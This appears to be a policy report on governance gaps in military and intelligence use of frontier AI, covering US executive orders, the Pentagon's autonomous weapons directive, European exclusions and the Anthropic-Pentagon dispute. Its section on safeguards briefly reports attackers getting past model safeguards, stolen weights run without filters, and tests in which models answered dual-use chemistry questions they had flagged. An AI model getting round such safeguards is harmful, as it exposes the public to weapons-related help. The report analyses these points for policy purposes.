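# Governance gaps in the national security use of frontier AI

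## What is meant by frontier AI, national security use and a governance gap?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These large models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write software, interpret images, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments deal with them in three ways. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them. Public testing bodies examine them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. Officials increasingly have a say in who gets the strongest models and when. A governance gap exists when a consequential use or risk lacks a rule, reliable information, an authority able to act, or someone answerable for it. Most of the examples are American because most frontier developers are American.

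### Models, safeguards and tests

There is no agreed point at which the frontier begins. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), from an international body based in Beijing, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no minimum size or computing power, but it includes specialised models and robots. A frontier model, then, is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. This definition is meant to change as models improve, because a rule with a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer among the most capable, but it requires someone to keep measuring capability.

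A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during its training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model, see what people do with it, or stop them from training it to stop refusing requests.

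The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones therefore matters a good deal to any policy of withholding models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. *After Mythos*, a spring 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The first estimate compares types of model and the second compares countries, but both imply that restricting a closed model delays wider access to similar capabilities by months.

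Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking who holds an account. Developers combine several safeguards because each one can fail. In tests reported in late 2025, skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to the same *International AI Safety Report* update. Safeguards also do not remove the dangerous ability itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it without the filters.

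A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does or what its owner permits. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's abilities. Testers who supply tools, many attempts and plenty of computing power will see more of a model's ability than testers who ask once, so a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

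The company Scale AI built one such test, DualChem, with the US government's testing centre and released it in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that roughly 30 frontier models were right about half the time, and the best of them about two thirds. Those scores measure capability; on safeguards, Scale found that models usually answered questions even after marking them as potentially dual-use. Neither result shows that a beginner with a chatbot could make a dangerous chemical. Testing that requires an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

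Military buyers worry instead about whether a model works. Mission testing checks whether it is reliable enough for a particular military or intelligence task. A model could be alarmingly good at chemistry and still be no use for reading satellite photographs.

### The state as user, examiner and gatekeeper

What counts as national security use depends mostly on who the user is. The American definition, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems or otherwise serves "a national security role", a phrase that can be read broadly. Taken literally, the definition also covers administrative uses, such as a chatbot that helps an intelligence agency with its expense claims. This report focuses on uses where an error or an abuse could lead to the loss of lives,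 liberty or secrets: analysing intelligence, supporting the choice of targets, and attacking or defending computer networks.

Targeting is the clearest example of the state as user. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of xAI's Grok model had run inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for analysing battlefield data and managing targets, during that year's war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Those figures cover Maven as a whole. Outsiders would also need to know how much of the work Grok did and what a person checked before each strike, but they do not have that information.

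As an examiner, the state tests models it may never use. NIST records that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Anyone could already download the model, so CAISI could do little more than warn people about it. CAISI can test some American companies' models earlier, under voluntary agreements. CIO Dive reported that its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, allow testing before a model reaches the public.

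The gatekeeper is whoever decides who may have a model. In April 2026 Anthropic played this role when it previewed Claude Mythos, a model that the company said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to a limited group of defenders. In June the government gained a role in such decisions through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities meet a classified threshold. Officials then work with willing developers to select the "trusted partners" who get these models early, while organizations outside that group, such as a hospital or water company that was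 not selected, have to wait.

One department can hold all three roles at once, and their aims conflict. The Pentagon wants the newest models quickly, but the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also judges how dangerous some of those models are, and careful evaluation takes time. Pressure to move quickly probably reaches the NSA's evaluators at times, though no public evidence shows that it has.

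### Four things that can be missing

People use "governance gap" for almost any complaint about government and AI. The term is more useful when they specify what is missing, and a hypothetical case makes the different kinds of gap easier to see.

Suppose an army uses a frontier model to classify vehicles in drone footage as military or civilian. The supplier updates the model, and it begins to mistake farm lorries for rocket launchers.

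- The army has a rule that every updated model must pass a fresh test, an inspector who can switch the model off, and a colonel who must answer for mistakes. But the supplier changed the model overnight and told nobody. Information is missing.
- The supplier announces the update and supplies the new error rates. The inspector has her switch and the colonel has his responsibility, but no regulation requires anyone to retest the model or set a limit on its errors. The rule is missing.
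- The rule exists, the test exposes the problem with lorries, and the colonel will have to answer for what follows. The model, however, runs on a shared system that neither he nor the inspector has the power to suspend. Authority is missing.
- The inspector has the rule, the failed test and the switch, and leaves the model running. Afterwards no court, parliament or superior can make her or anyone else explain the decision or bear a consequence. Accountability is missing.

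The farmer in the lorry is in the same danger every time, but the remedies are very different. A new regulation does not help an inspector who lacks a switch. Better testing supplies information but leaves the other three absences as they were, so an alarming test result does not by itself show that a new law is necessary.

In real cases, more than one thing is usually missing. The United States lacks a rule, because federal law does not oblige developers to submit models for testing before release, and Executive Order 14409 states that it does not create a licence. This leads to missing information, because companies often run their strongest models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, and Rosen and Covino describe the testing of those internal models as "voluntary and uneven". They also point to missing authority, since CAISI has no statutory basis. An administration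 can therefore reshape the centre without asking Congress, and this one has renamed it twice.

Information can exist without reaching the people who need it. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST has since invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, but a guide to method is a poor substitute for results. A classified finding may meet a general's needs while legislators and hospital staff know nothing about it.

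Accountability is the hardest of the four to check from outside. In NSPM-11, the White House keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use but, as is standard in such documents, gives nobody a right to enforce the memorandum in court. These officials are therefore answerable only to those above them, and whether that is enough depends on what happens inside the chain of command. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study used public information and excluded military uses, so the weakness it found may or may not extend to armed forces.

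The absence of a rule is a governance gap only if it has important consequences. The lack of a regulation on which typeface an intelligence agency uses for its AI summaries is not one. The stakes are obvious in targeting or the release of a hacking tool, but people can agree on the stakes and still disagree about whether a particular rule was doing any good. For example, in NSPM-11 the White House complains that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" and rescinds the previous national security memorandum on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, announced the same document under the title *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both sides could agree on exactly what had been removed, but they would still disagree about whether this opened a gap, because they weigh the risk of abuse and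 the harm from delay differently.

Calling something a "gap" is therefore partly a value judgement. Whether a rule exists, whether anyone tested a model and whether an official can suspend it are factual questions, but whether an absence matters enough to justify filling it is a judgement. Timing complicates that judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Anyone who alleges a gap should be able to say what could go wrong, to whom, and which of the four absences allows it. A government can leave a gap deliberately as well as by oversight, and the refusal to license models in Executive Order 14409 was deliberate.

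### The bodies involved

- The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes; it is the main military user of frontier models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, leads the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities.
- CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks on $10 million a year; by late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of the documents that matter use the older name.
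- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to civilian agencies.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, publishes part of what it finds, and has about eight times CAISI's budget, by the figures in the ABC News story.
- The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while DeepSeek and Z.ai are among the Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

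### Chronology

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) and Fudan University (2026) give several of these dates.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- October 2024: Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
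- December 2025: Trump signs an order on a national AI policy framework.
- March 2026: The White House issues legislative recommendations on AI.
- April 2026: Anthropic previews Claude Mythos.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

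## Which rules bind armed forces and intelligence agencies that use frontier AI?

Soldiers and intelligence officers who use AI must obey constitutions, surveillance statutes, military discipline and the laws of war, but very little of that law mentions AI. In the United States, the rules written specifically for AI are mostly presidential and departmental policies, which the executive can change without congressional approval. NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, replaced the broadest of these policies and ordered a rewrite of another, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

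### What NSPM-11 orders

The memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove obstacles and make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Under adaptation, they draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Assurance requires that systems be secure and tested, and that no supplier can switch one off or materially change it without the government's approval, a demand that followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Accountability prohibits agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

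The surveillance ban adds less than it seems to, because it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful. It would probably allow a programme that an agency's lawyers have approved, such as AI analysis of location data bought from brokers. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) ranks these civil liberties commitments among the clearest in any American AI policy, but points out that no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement backs them. Other parts of the memorandum do require reporting. For example, an agency head who exempts a company from the contract rules must tell two presidential assistants in writing within 30 days. The National Security Act helps a little, because it requires the president to ensure that Congress's intelligence committees are told promptly of illegal intelligence activity. But that duty is of little use until someone in government concludes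 that the activity was illegal.

The White House also defines the qualities it wants in a system. Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to keep performing as circumstances change, including in conditions the system was not designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor the system and its results and take corrective action.

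The hypothetical model that sorts vehicles in drone footage is reliable if it recognises farm lorries in the clear weather specified for it, and robust if it still recognises them in a dust storm. Engineers can steer it if they can make it flag doubtful cases instead of guessing, and the army can control it if someone notices its mistakes and can stop it. These definitions are sensible, but they contain no numbers. The phrase "as required" lets whoever writes the requirement set the acceptable error rate, which could be one lorry in a thousand or one in five.

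The White House ordered a classified annex to the policy within 90 days, and outsiders cannot tell whether it tightens or loosens the public text. Nobody can enforce NSPM-11 in court, so a person whom an agency wrongly watched with AI can sue only under a statute or the Constitution. The memorandum also cannot override a statute.

### What lapsed with NSM-25

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, also pressed agencies to adopt the technology. Its companion, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, listed nine purposes for which agencies could not use AI. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. All nine prohibitions therefore lapsed as rules about AI, although other law and policy still cover much of the same conduct.

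| What the 2024 framework prohibited | What still restricts it |
|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights | The First Amendment; limits in the Privacy Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | The Constitution; Executive Order 14086 for signals intelligence; NSPM-11's own ban on censorship |
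| Unlawfully disadvantaging people for traits such as race, sex or religion | Constitutional equal protection; Executive Order 14086 for signals intelligence |
| Inferring a person's emotional state, with narrow exceptions | No specific federal ban |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone | No specific federal ban |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | The law-of-war duty to take feasible precautions; Pentagon targeting procedures |
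| Making the final decision on someone's immigration status | Immigration law, which assigns these decisions to officials |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequate warnings | Intelligence Community Directive 203, which makes analysts describe their sources and uncertainty |
| Removing the human from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons | A statement of policy in the defence authorization act for 2025 |

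Two of the nine prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct, so their loss changes little. The clearest losses are the bans on reading emotions and on inferring traits from biometric data. In 2025, if a vendor had offered an agency a model that supposedly detects hostility in travellers' faces, the agency's lawyers could have cited a rule against it. Now they would have to argue from general constitutional principles, which may not protect a foreigner abroad at all. Commanders must still take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, but an AI system no longer has to undergo rigorous testing before it estimates how many civilians are in a building.

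The framework also allowed "high-impact" uses under certain conditions. These uses included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and deploying malicious software that could rewrite itself without human oversight. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, arrange an independent review and train the operators. It then had to monitor the system and list it in an annual inventory. Chief AI officers could waive these steps.

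EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no such framework and tells agencies little about how to protect the rights it mentions. This is true of the public text. It is harder to judge how much protection the old framework gave, because it lasted less than twenty months and there is little public evidence of how agencies applied it. Nobody could enforce it in court either. Still, an analyst who wants to refuse an improper request is better off with a list of forbidden uses than with a general instruction to respect civil liberties.

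The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. It names no mission that one of the nine prohibitions had obstructed, which weakens its case considerably.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends targets

The most important rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart for officials and a new working group but imposed no major new limits.

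Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, cites the congressional researcher Kelley Sayler's explanation that this does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The weapon must also pass realistic tests, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and break off or seek human input if it cannot stay within those limits.

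Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve entry into service. The deputy secretary can waive the process for an urgent military need, and the directive exempts some supervised defences, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship.

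All this depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon system, which the directive defines as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Suppose a language model reads intercepted messages and drone reports and recommends fifty buildings to bomb, and an officer approves thirty of them. The model fires nothing, so officials may not regard it as part of a weapon system. If they do count the model and the missile as one system, the officer's approval makes that system semi-autonomous. That category expressly includes equipment that finds possible targets, points them out to operators and helps set priorities, so long as the operator chooses what to engage. Semi-autonomous weapons have to meet the directive's general standards but are generally exempt from the two senior reviews.

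The directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" altogether, so an AI agent that chooses which networks to attack needs no approval under it, even though hacking is one of the things frontier models do best.

When a model recommends targets, nearly everything depends on the officer who approves them. The Maven figures from the Iran war, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, average about one target every three minutes. Many people were presumably working at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given strike. But the directive sets no minimum time for review and does not define "appropriate" judgment in numbers.

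In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials read the definition too narrowly because they look for a drone or a munition, when the software commanding it may select the target. They would extend the definition to any agent, embodied or not, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also want the United States to field more autonomous systems, and to do so faster. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) also calls for updated definitions. Yet the CSIS wording would still leave out the model in the example, because an officer intervenes between its recommendation and the strike. Covering that model would require a rule about advice that distinguishes a list of targets from the ordinary sorting of intelligence. Without that distinction, senior reviewers would also have to approve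 much of the ordinary software used in intelligence work.

Congress has not enacted the directive's standards, but it has required the Pentagon to report on them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Basumallik and colleagues recount that lawmakers have since required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive and annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, although a classified annex may accompany it.

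These duties inform a few committees but don't stop the rule from changing. Under current law, the defence secretary could weaken the human judgment requirement and would only have to brief Congress. Drafts of the next defence bill would limit the secretary's freedom to do this. One of the few flat bans already in statute concerns a model's origin. The defence act for 2026 bars certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's.

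### The documents due on 3 September

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. Shanahan, a veteran of such policy work, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was tight. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that a weaker directive risked friendly fire and civilian harm.

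In early December, three months after the deadline, the 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version. The Pentagon could have met the deadline by issuing a revision internally and briefing only the defence committees, but that would be a change of practice, since earlier versions were public.

The same deadline applied to a policy for governing AI in national security systems, the computer systems that handle classified, military and intelligence work. The White House assigned the policy to its budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems. A further memorandum re-established the committee in June, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity*. This policy does not seem to have been published either, and it too may exist in restricted form.

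The lack of a new policy matters more than the lack of a new directive, because the Pentagon's old directive stays in force until it is replaced, whereas the 2024 framework no longer applies. NSPM-11 says that the new policy should follow civilian rules where appropriate, in particular budget office memorandum M-25-21. That memorandum requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Copying those duties into the new policy would restore much of what the framework required, though not necessarily its list of forbidden uses. Until the policy appears, intelligence agencies have their own internal policies and the general language of NSPM-11.

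Plans for fielding autonomous weapons have a fuller public timetable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wants its new drone headquarters to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

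### Exclusions in Europe and drafting at the United Nations

European AI law is much stricter than American law for civilian products, but it mostly doesn't cover military use. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a contractor runs them, and leaves national security to the member states. Because of the word "exclusively", a military system falls under the Act if a police force uses it for ordinary law enforcement, and a developer that sells one model to both hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product. But EU officials cannot use the Act to inspect how an army uses the same model to choose targets.

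The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has a similar gap. It does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions.

That understanding has some force in Europe because other law supports it. The European Convention on Human Rights covers intelligence agencies, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system of bulk interception had violated it. British law requires a judicial commissioner to approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and a special tribunal hears complaints from people who suspect surveillance but cannot prove it. Both safeguards would apply to an agency that used a frontier model to search intercepted messages,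 although neither was designed for AI.

By contrast, policy governs British military AI, much as it does American military AI. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, though that wording is about as vague as "appropriate". A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the ministry's ethical principles into duties for its staff, including the appointment of senior officers responsible for AI. The ministry can rewrite both the 2022 promise and the directive.

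Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported that month, and gave experts two years to produce a text. They did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In a 2022 working paper, China reserved the "unacceptable" category for weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch. That definition would leave out many weapons, including any that could be switched off. Recent drafts also describe systems that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention, so a treaty based on them would not cover models that only make recommendations, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover either.

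### Is existing law enough?

The case for keeping the current rules is stronger than critics usually admit. The laws of war apply whatever tool a commander uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and refrain from strikes whose expected civilian harm is excessive. A reckless casualty estimate is equally bad whether it comes from a spreadsheet or a language model. Military lawyers already review new weapons. Rules about a particular technology go out of date, and slow approval can also lead to civilian deaths if the delayed system would have detected civilians in a targeted building.

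Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, accepts much of this. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, he finds more continuity than change in NSPM-11 and thinks human responsibility within the chain of command is the right way to govern military AI. He adds that this approach works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that many people trust the Trump White House to do so.

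Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable to the memorandum but thinks it leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" use means. He wants Congress to set the limits on domestic surveillance, along with the main assurance and accountability duties. That seems right for surveillance at least, because the executive would otherwise interpret the limits on its own power in secret.

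EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because American law protects noncitizens too, including permanent residents. The memorandum cannot take those rights away, but an official who drafts agency guidance from its wording could easily overlook them, and the people affected might never find out. American courts offer them limited help. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance could not sue because they had not shown that it was happening or certainly about to happen.

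The laws of war have a related weakness. A commander who ignored an obvious danger can be held responsible under them, but they do not state how often a model may be wrong before a careful commander should stop relying on it. If nobody tested the model or foresaw the error, a civilian may be killed without any officer being guilty.

Limited evidence suggests that the chain of command gets only partial compliance when its AI guidance is optional. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. A 2021 memo asks such projects to follow six "responsible AI" tenets, and most of those surveyed had taken at least initial steps to do so. Four officials said their project's requirements were not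 aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers do not establish a rate for the whole department.

In 2023, the division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had three, and the watchdog thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 suggests why: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

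## Can an AI company limit what a government does with its model?

Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 told officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic was already a supplier, under terms that ruled out two uses, and it refused to drop those limits. The Pentagon could have just bought another company's model, but it also declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal. An AI company can ask for limits and a government can agree to them, but it is less clear how much a company can lose by insisting, or whether its limits have much effect on a classified network it cannot see into.

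### From negotiation to blacklist

A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the policy for Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, was looser than the commercial one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes its terms in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Agencies could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time. It granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

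That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked for Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, though a better model might one day remove that objection.

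On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implies that the government can't do without it.

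Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a firm that supplied army canteens from using Claude to write its invoices. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

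Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two statutes, which different courts review. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one of the two designations, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war.

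The final rulings also favored different sides. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. By then the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven, its targeting software.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In California, the government appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal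 until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The Washington case was still open and unsettled in November.

### Two statutes and one set of facts

The designation that Lin struck down came under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed that law after a Senate committee warned in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin read it as a law about covert acts, which do not include a company's open arguments about its contract.

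She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the law's main safeguards. The secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters discussed none. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it instead.

The designation that survived came under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the risk was real even if Anthropic meant well, because the company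 shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot use an old version for ever. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law must involve deception, because the verbs next to it describe sabotage and malice, and that the law therefore does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

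Henderson has the better argument. Every software company decides how its next version will behave, so on the majority's reading almost any supplier could qualify, and only the secretary's restraint would protect them. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic similarly objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The title of CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) suggests that the technology industry's trade association shares the worry about uncertainty.

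The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement, because the courts also differed on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its speech. They differed partly because Lin was judging a much larger set of penalties. A ban that reached the Federal Housing Finance Agency is hard to explain as protection for military operations, whereas excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems follows more naturally from a failed negotiation. Still, Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding.

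For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including any that contractors supply, but civilian agencies may buy it and defence contractors may use it in their other work. The episode could still deter other AI companies from limiting government use of their models. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. In her dissent, Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or risk the same label.

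### What the other suppliers signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic and published extracts the next day. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the basic permission Anthropic had refused. It also contains qualifications, including that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

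The clause on human control in OpenAI's contract forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says its contract locks in the standards that were in force when it signed. This is plausible for the clause on testing, which cites the directive's January 2023 edition, but less convincing for the clause on human control, which gives no date.

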